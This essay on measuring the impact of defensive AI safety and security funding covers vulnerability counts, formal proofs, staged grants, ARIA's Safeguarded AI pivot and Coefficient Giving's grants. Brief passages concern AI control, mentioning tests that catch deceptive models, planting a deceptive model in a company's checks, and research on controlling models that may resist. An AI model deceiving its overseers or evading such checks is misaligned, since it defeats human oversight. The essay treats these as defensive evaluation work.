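Security teams often report how many flaws they have found, which is easy to count but can be misleading. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 security flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in version 148, according to Techzine. The number rose because Mozilla had a better search tool, not because Firefox had become ten times more dangerous.

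Flaws also have to pass through several stages before anyone is safer. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives figures for Anthropic's search of 281 open-source projects, as of 22 May 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model found | 23,019 |
| Flaws that outside security firms had reviewed | 1,900 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed as real | 1,726 |
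| Flaws reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 |
| Flaws that the maintainers had fixed | 97 |

The top number is more than 200 times the bottom one, and a press release could use either. The maintainers had little time to fix the flaws before the count, so 97 probably understates how many they eventually fixed. But Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that checking, reporting and fixing flaws, rather than finding them, now limits progress.

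Anthropic has since made these counts harder to inflate. Its public dashboard separates the stages, and in November 2026 three totals fell because it had removed duplicate and withdrawn findings (Anthropic, 2026). For each flaw that is still secret, it also publishes a hash, a short code computed from a full description of the flaw. Changing even one word would produce a different code, so once the flaw is public, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic has not rewritten its account. Funders could ask grantees to commit to test results or forecasts in the same way.

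The number of flaws still in the software matters more than the number found, and two teams searching separately can help estimate it. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 50 are probably about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 100. The teams found 80 between them, leaving about 20. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are hard for both teams to find, which the earlier evidence on correlated failure suggests is often the case.

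Rewards can distort these counts too. A team paid for each flaw it finds will look for trivial ones, and a team paid for each fix may patch carelessly. The age of the oldest unfixed serious flaw is harder to manipulate and closer to what an attacker cares about.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, working with the company Theorem, had proved safety properties of 123 open-source software libraries. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language report from Ukraine, describes the method. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into exact mathematical statements, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points, the places where data come in, would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. When Claude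 found a flaw, it fixed the code and wrote a proof for the new version.

This is a much stronger result than passing a test, because a proof covers every input within its limits. The project also found flaws that ordinary testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of data and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. But 123 libraries and 239 entry points are counts of what Claude produced. To learn how much harm the work avoided, a funder would have to follow it through several more steps:

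| Step | Evidence a funder could collect | Why the step might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The proof covers what attackers do | A review by people who attack software for a living | The flaw lies outside the proved property |
| The proof covers the software people run | The share of users with the same version and type of chip | The proofs apply only to single-threaded programs for RISC-V chips, in a model of Linux |
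| Maintainers accept the fixes | The number of fixes in official releases | Nobody has time to review them |
| Users install the new release | Downloads, and scans for old versions | Old copies stay inside other products |
| Attackers would have used the flaw | Attacks on organisations that still have the old version | No attacker would have found it, or it was too awkward to use |

Even when a proof is correct, there can be flaws in software it doesn't cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes testing a proved version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and finding a memory flaw in the software that runs the proof language, which the proof didn't cover. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying small, widely used programs, with concrete plans for getting people to adopt the verified code. This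 would help with the later steps in the table.

Paying for each proof would be a mistake, because a team could choose libraries that hardly anyone uses, or prove that a program is safe only for very short inputs. The number of proofs would rise quickly, but almost nobody would be safer. The funder could instead choose the libraries itself, based on how many important systems depend on them, and have an outside expert approve each mathematical statement before work on its proof starts.

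### Staggered rollouts

If a defence can't reach everyone at once, a funder can use the delay to measure the defence's effect. Suppose 300 water utilities are due to receive a security tool. The funder picks 100 at random to get it now, 100 to get it in six months and 100 to get it in a year. For the first six months, the 200 utilities still waiting are the comparison group, so a general rise in attacks affects both groups and doesn't distort the result. Every utility eventually gets the tool, which makes the plan easier to justify than permanently refusing it to some.

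Utilities should get the tool in random order. If the best-run utilities volunteer to go first, their records will look better whether or not the tool works. Even with a random order, a rollout of this size can't detect a change in a 1 percent yearly risk, but it can show whether utilities with the tool fix flaws faster or resist simulated attacks better.

Attackers can make a staggered rollout misleading by changing targets. Suppose criminals break into 20 of 200 utilities a year. Half of the utilities get a new defence, and the criminals switch to the other half. The protected group now has no break-ins and the unprotected group has 20, so the defence looks perfect, but the total hasn't changed. The comparison can also understate the benefit if protected utilities pass on what they learn to their neighbours. The funder should track the total number of break-ins as well as the difference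 between the groups.

Suppliers may give the early sites far more attention than they could give every site. A funder can limit this by setting each site's hours of support in the contract and by revisiting the first sites after a year.

### Expert forecasts

When nothing else is available, a funder can ask experts for the probability of a harm with and without the work. Forecasts of rare events are hard to check, though. After a quiet year, a forecaster who put the risk at 1 percent looks as accurate as one who put it at 0.5 percent. Funders can use the survey of 272 experts on AI risks to set priorities, but not to confirm that a given programme worked.

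A funder can judge forecasters by checking many of their forecasts together. If someone gives 100 unrelated events a 1 percent chance each, about one should happen. If five happen, the forecaster was almost certainly too optimistic, because if the forecasts were right, the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 300. The test is most informative about events like the ones in it, and skill at forecasting software flaws may not carry over to disasters.

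Forecasts are also easy to bias. A grantee can suggest friendly experts or word the question so vaguely that the forecast almost has to come true, and experts who work in a field may want its funding to continue. If experts lower their risk estimates after reading the grantee's report, the report may have persuaded them even though the danger hasn't changed. It is better to include some forecasters from outside the field, collect each forecaster's answers separately, and ask about events the funder can observe before the grant ends, such as whether at least 50 utilities still use a tool in two years.

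### Choosing measures before paying

Funders should choose measures at the start of a grant, because afterwards everyone will be tempted to pick the ones that improved. Suppose a funder plans to spend $3 million over two years on security help for 150 hospitals, with 150 similar hospitals as a comparison. Each hospital has a 4 percent chance a year of a serious attack, which costs $5 million on average.

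1. *Estimate how many harms will happen.* The comparison hospitals should have about 12 attacks in two years. That is too few to detect even an 80 percent fall reliably.
2. *Work out how large a fall would matter.* The 12 attacks would cost $60 million, so by break-even analysis the grant pays for itself if it prevents 5 percent of them. Detecting a fall that small would take about 6,100 attacks. The grant could be an excellent use of money without the attack figures ever showing it, so the funder needs leading measures.
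3. *Measure an early step and a late one.* The early measure could be the share of serious flaws that hospitals fix within 30 days. The late one could be the success rate of simulated attacks. If testers get into 60 percent of unprotected hospitals and 30 percent of protected ones, testing 40 hospitals in each group would probably be enough to show the difference.
4. *Ask how each measure could improve without making anyone safer.* Hospitals could fix the easy flaws on time and ignore the hard ones, so the funder should also track the oldest serious flaw still open. If a measure could easily rise for a useless project and no second measure would catch this, the funder should drop it.
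5. *Record the starting point.* The funder should choose the 150 hospitals at random and measure all 300 before any help arrives.
6. *Fix the definitions and the analysis.* The plan should state what counts as a serious flaw and who decides. Waymo publishes its human benchmarks and its methods before it has enough miles to use them, and the Swedish researchers set their 20 percent margin in the trial's protocol. The funder could publish its plan, or a hash of it if the details would help attackers.
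7. *Pay someone else to do the measuring.* The testers should answer to the funder, and their fee should not depend on the result.
8. *Write down which results would count as good, bad or unclear.* The funder will need these when it decides whether to renew the grant.

A $50,000 grant can't support all of this. A few written forecasts and a check on who uses the work may be enough for a grant that small.

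A funder of a test for AI deception could measure early on how many of an outside group's deceptive models the test catches, and later whether an AI company changed or delayed a release because of the results. If no release has changed after two years, the company's models may have been honest, the test may be weak, or the company may have ignored the results. The funder can help distinguish these explanations by arranging with the company's leaders for outsiders to occasionally slip a deceptive model into the company's normal checks, without telling the staff who run them, and then seeing whether anyone stops the model.

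## When to continue, expand or stop funding

Investors in start-ups usually put more money into the companies that are winning, which they can recognize by their growing customer numbers and rising share prices. A funder of defensive work gets neither signal. If it pays one team to secure water utilities and another to secure hospitals, and a year passes without a break-in at either, it can't tell which team deserves the larger grant. It will be tempted to pick the one that publishes more or is better known.

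Successful defensive projects also run out of room to grow. If 80 of a region's 100 water utilities already use a free security tool, another grant to spread it there can reach only 20 more.

A funder can replace the investor's rule by releasing money in stages, with written conditions for each stage, and by recording forecasts before it pays. It can also judge separately whether the team did the work, whether anyone adopted it and whether the danger still matters.

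### Learning a success rate

Suppose a funder backs 60 projects, each with a 10 percent chance of becoming a hit. It should expect six hits, but about 14 percent of the time it will see three or fewer, and it could easily mistake its true rate for 5 percent. A funder whose true rate is 5 percent will see six or more hits about 8 percent of the time and could make the opposite mistake. Small portfolios are much more misleading:

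| Number of projects | Result that looks like a rate of 5 percent or less | Chance of that result if the true rate is 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | one hit or none | 39 percent |
| 60 | three hits or fewer | 14 percent |
| 100 | five hits or fewer | 6 percent |
| 200 | ten hits or fewer | 1 percent |

A funder that makes 20 grants a year needs ten years to reach 200, and then has to wait for the last projects to finish. By then its staff and methods may have changed, so the rate it has measured may no longer apply. It will learn even more slowly if its projects share assumptions and tend to fail together.

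Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, has said that it is harder to learn from an approach in which failures are common. Twenty failures in a row favoured the critic who put the success rate at 2 percent over the staff who put it at 10 percent. A single failure makes an undecided observer only 52 percent sure that the critic is right, while a single success makes the observer 83 percent sure that the staff are right. The rare successes are therefore far more informative, but in defensive work they are also the hardest results to see. If a funder notices only half of its successes, a true success rate of 10 percent will look like 5 percent however many grants it makes.

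### Attempts to count the hits

In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016), Peter Hurford proposed testing hits-based funding on historical data. The study would add up the value of the greatest successes of the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, then divide it by their total spending. Hurford offered $1,500 for the work, later raised to $2,000, and a volunteer came forward. In August 2017 Hurford reported that the study wasn't feasible in that form, and nobody appears to have completed it since. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000.

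Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, made a much smaller count. The fund supports work on long-term risks, including AI safety. Sempere looked at 23 grants from two rounds, at least two years after the money went out:

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
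| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40 percent and suggests the fund may have been taking about the right amount of risk. But the successes, in the first two rows of the table, make up 48 percent of the grants and 41 percent of the money. If all six grants with little information had also succeeded, the rate would be 74 percent of grants. Sempere relied on brief online searches, and follow-up on some grants showed that the work existed but was unpublished or hard to find.

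Sempere counted a grant as successful if it met expectations, so the count can't show how many grants were hits. One grant paid Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Sempere rated it more successful than expected because average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but notes that its value depends mainly on whether the videos lead to more researchers, more donors or wider social change, which is hard to measure. Most of the individual ratings are private because a mistaken bad review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, so outsiders can't check them.

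Funders of global development can do better because they can measure more of the benefits of their grants. The American aid agency USAID ran a fund, Development Innovation Ventures, that made 327 grants over 14 years. USAID's *DIV Fact Sheet* (2024) gives a social return of $17 per dollar for the early grants, based on a 2021 study by the economist Michael Kremer and colleagues. According to CSIS's *Donor Funding Models for Innovation*, the estimate covers five investments. Adding up the benefits of a few big successes is close to what Hurford wanted, but a funder of AI safety would struggle to put a dollar value on its five best grants.

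Research agencies modelled on DARPA have little data of this kind either. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (Issues in Science and Technology), Adam Russell, who led ARPA-H in its first months, reports an unofficial consensus that 5 to 30 percent of programmes should succeed. Out of 60, that is 3 to 18 successes, so an agency could be doing badly or very well and still be within the range. Russell wants agencies to record managers' predictions, study what went wrong and track their failure rates. He also says that an agency with no technical failures may be taking too little risk.

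### Paying in stages

Development Innovation Ventures awarded grants in three stages, according to the Center for Global Development. Small grants paid for pilots, larger ones for rigorous tests such as randomised trials, and the largest for expanding what had worked.

Staging lowers the cost per hit only if the early test can tell good projects from bad ones. Suppose twenty projects cost $10 million each and two will become hits. Funding all of them costs $200 million, or $100 million per hit. Now suppose the funder pays $1 million to each project, then the remaining $9 million only to those that pass a test. If 90 percent of the future hits pass and 30 percent of the others do, about seven projects continue. The total is about $85 million for an average of 1.8 hits, or $47 million per hit. If the test is worthless and half of each group passes, the funder pays $110 million for an average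 of one hit, which is more per hit than funding every project in full.

The American energy research agency ARPA-E uses a more hands-on version. According to the National Academies, the law requires its programme directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used the agency's internal data and found that staff often changed projects after they began, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Funders of defensive work should probably expect the same, because missed milestones are easier to see than prevented harms. Projects that staff shortened or cut were less likely to produce early research results than projects of a similar final size. This may be because staff correctly identified weak projects, or because the cuts damaged reasonable ones.

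For a team building a test for AI deception, the conditions could look like this:

| Stage | Condition for the next payment | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Build the test, $1 million | It catches at least 80 percent of the deceptive models that an outside group prepares, and flags few honest ones | The outside group |
| Try it at one company, $2 million | The company runs it on every new model for six months | The funder, from the company's records |
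| Spread it, $5 million | Three companies agree to share the cost of keeping it up to date | The funder, from signed agreements |

The funder should write these conditions before making the first payment. For research, a useful negative result should count as meeting them. Russell describes agencies where managers decide by instinct and then use DARPA's standard questions to justify the decision.

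### Forecasts on the record

A funder can learn faster from ordinary events than from big successes. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, explains that Coefficient Giving's staff attach probabilities to what a grantee will do, such as a 70 percent chance of reaching the first milestone within a year. They record the claim, its probability and a date in a short form, and someone later marks the claim true, false or not assessed. One example in Prieto's *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022) gives an 80 percent chance that a research institute will hire at least two postdoctoral researchers by 1 July 2022.

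A funder that makes five such forecasts for each of 60 grants has 300 results to learn from. If staff gave every event a 60 percent chance and only 45 percent happened, bad luck probably doesn't explain the gap. The evidence is weaker than 300 independent results would be, because a team that misses one milestone will often miss the next.

The person who made a forecast usually scores it too, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2022, and the scored forecasts aren't a random sample. A funder could fix both problems by having a colleague score a random selection. Vague wording is also common. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that old long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to judge. A funder can check a forecast that "at least one company will run the test before a release by June 2028", but not one that "the test will influence AI companies".

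### Three separate judgments

A funder who asks only whether a grant "worked" will mix up three things. The team may have done what it promised without anyone using the result, or people may be using it against a danger that has faded. Each combination calls for a different decision:

| Did the team do the work? | Has anyone adopted it? | Does the danger still matter? | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|---|
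| Yes | Yes | Yes | Continue, and expand if there are more users to reach |
| Yes | No | Yes | Pay for adoption for a fixed period, then stop |
| Yes | Yes or no | No | Finish the current stage and close |
| No | No | Yes | Stop funding this team and try another approach |

The funder can learn almost nothing from a team's progress about whether its work is still needed, so somebody has to check on the danger itself. The funder also has to watch for other defences, which can make a grant unnecessary even while the danger is growing.

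### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, redirected its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme for this reason. The programme runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan for a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical proof to check that another AI system stays within agreed limits. Some teams would build the tools for writing and checking proofs, one organisation would train leading AI models to use them, and other teams would apply the results to problems such as balancing an electricity grid.

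For the model training, ARIA planned a single grant of £18 million to a non-profit. It offered up to five teams money to spend three and a half months on full proposals, and in June 2025 it invited anyone to apply. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA asked applicants for 30 to 50 pages and at least £3.6 million in conditional promises from other funders. Applicants also had to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did the job, then predict how their results would improve over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. Any funder would do well to request a similar prediction, because it helps separate the grant's effect from progress that would have happened without it.

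In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he now expected ordinary AI models to gain many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to develop. He said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, an independent evaluator, had also exceeded expectations. He was responding to a trend across the last four or five models rather than to a single release.

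Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told his colleague Nora Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose no team. The technology officer suggested stopping immediately. Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved it on a call.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the proof tools and widened their scope. Ammann, who has since become director, gives a second reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026. An international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA also cancelled a planned funding round for applications such as electricity grids and turned to cybersecurity. It let existing application projects finish, considered extending the few that had made exceptional progress, and left the tool contracts unchanged.

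According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency is now funding eight cybersecurity projects. Its newest funding call, also on ARIA's site, puts teams on eight-week cycles and has a separate group attack each system the teams verify. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and may fund none of them, so it should be easier to stop funding next time.

The decision looks right because ARIA acted before spending the £18 million, found a use for the money and kept its promises to existing teams. About a year later, Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries supported Dalrymple's forecast. But those proofs cover crashes in software, which is a long way from proving that an AI system will run a power grid safely. General models may therefore not yet be able to do everything the cancelled grant was for.

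The process could have been better. Four people made the decision in a few conversations, and Dalrymple's account includes no threshold set in advance and no outside review. By then, some applicants had probably almost finished long proposals and persuaded donors to promise millions of pounds. ARIA could have tested ordinary models on the target tasks every three months and announced in advance the level at which it would cancel the grant. It might then have stopped earlier, and applicants would have known the risk. But a slower process might have awarded the money simply because the competition was under way.

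### How Coefficient Giving judges its AI safety grants

Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), one of its grantmakers writes that staff learn from the results of past grants and from private information about grantees. When they renew grants, they focus on expanding the best performers. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. The Epoch AI grant is more than double what the foundation gave Epoch AI over the previous four years.

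The fullest public list of successes is in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). The evidence mostly concerns whether grantees did the work and whether others adopted it:

| Grant | Evidence the foundation offers | What a reviewer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench and LAB-Bench, which test AI models' hacking and biology skills | Evaluators use them before models are released | A release that a company delayed or changed because of a result |
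| Epoch AI | Praise from well-known people, citations by governments and newspapers, an award | A decision that would have been different without its data |
| Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may resist | Other institutions, including UK AISI, now do similar work | Tests of the methods inside AI companies, and an estimate of when others would have begun |
| Theorem, which works on proofs for AI-written code | It grew from a research nonprofit into a start-up with private backing | Fewer serious flaws in its users' software |
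| MATS, a training programme for researchers | It reports that 80 percent of former participants work in AI safety and security | The careers of similar applicants whom it turned down |
| BlueDot Impact, which runs courses | More than 4,500 people trained, some now at AI companies and the UN | The same comparison |

Without a comparison to the applicants MATS narrowly rejected, the 80 percent figure could greatly overstate the programme's effect. If 60 percent of those applicants also went on to work in AI safety, the programme changed the careers of only about 20 in every 100 participants. That might still be an excellent use of money, but a funder can't judge that from the 80 percent figure alone.

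The foundation published the list to attract donors who could give at least $250,000 a year, so it chose good examples. Successes picked from hundreds of grants would look much the same whether 3 percent or 30 percent of the grants were hits. The foundation admits in the same essay that it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. It has been less open about some individual grants. A reader commenting on the foundation's post called its grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight and asked for a public account of what went wrong.

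However, the foundation does pay for disagreement. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen describe an essay contest meant to change the foundation's views on AI risk. The foundation gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged those views. It has also funded groups that reached opposite conclusions about whether AI helps people make biological weapons.

An independent reviewer could start with a random sample of 40 grants from the complete list, including those that ended quietly. If 32 of the 40 teams had done what they promised, the share across all grants would probably be between about 65 and 90 percent. The sample would be too small to measure the hit rate, but much better evidence than a list of favourites. The reviewer would need the original forecasts, grantees' private reports and interviews with the people meant to use the work. The foundation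 could keep individual ratings private, as Sempere did, and publish the totals. Finding a reviewer may be the hardest part, because many people who understand AI safety well have received money from Coefficient Giving or hope to.

### Good and bad reasons to stop

A funder has good reason to stop when the threat has changed, for example because attackers have abandoned a method or the software that a tool protects has gone out of use. The funder should look for direct evidence of this, such as a fall in attacks on organisations without the defence. It should also allow for the cost of restarting if the threat returns.

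Lack of adoption is another good reason to stop funding, provided the team has had a fair chance. If a free security tool has no regular users two years after its release, even though the team has spoken to the utilities and fixed their complaints, more engineering is unlikely to help. The funder should find out why the utilities aren't using the tool before it closes the grant, because they may like the tool but have nobody to install it.

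A better defence can also make a good project unnecessary, as ordinary AI models did at ARIA. The funder should then compare what the project will add from now on with what the remaining money could do elsewhere, and ignore what it has already spent. If ordinary models will match a team's results in three months, the team's work brings protection only three months sooner. A project may still be worth keeping as a backup if it would fail for different reasons from the new defence.

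The absence of harm is a bad reason to stop funding a programme against a rare danger. Ten years without harm barely change the chance that the programme works, so if it was worth its cost at the start, it almost certainly still is.

Years without an incident are better evidence that a threat has passed if the harm used to be common and has also stopped in places without the defence. If a type of attack hit 20 unprotected hospitals a year and then hit none for two years, the attackers have probably abandoned it. If it stopped only at the protected hospitals, the defence is probably working, and cutting its funding could bring the attacks back.
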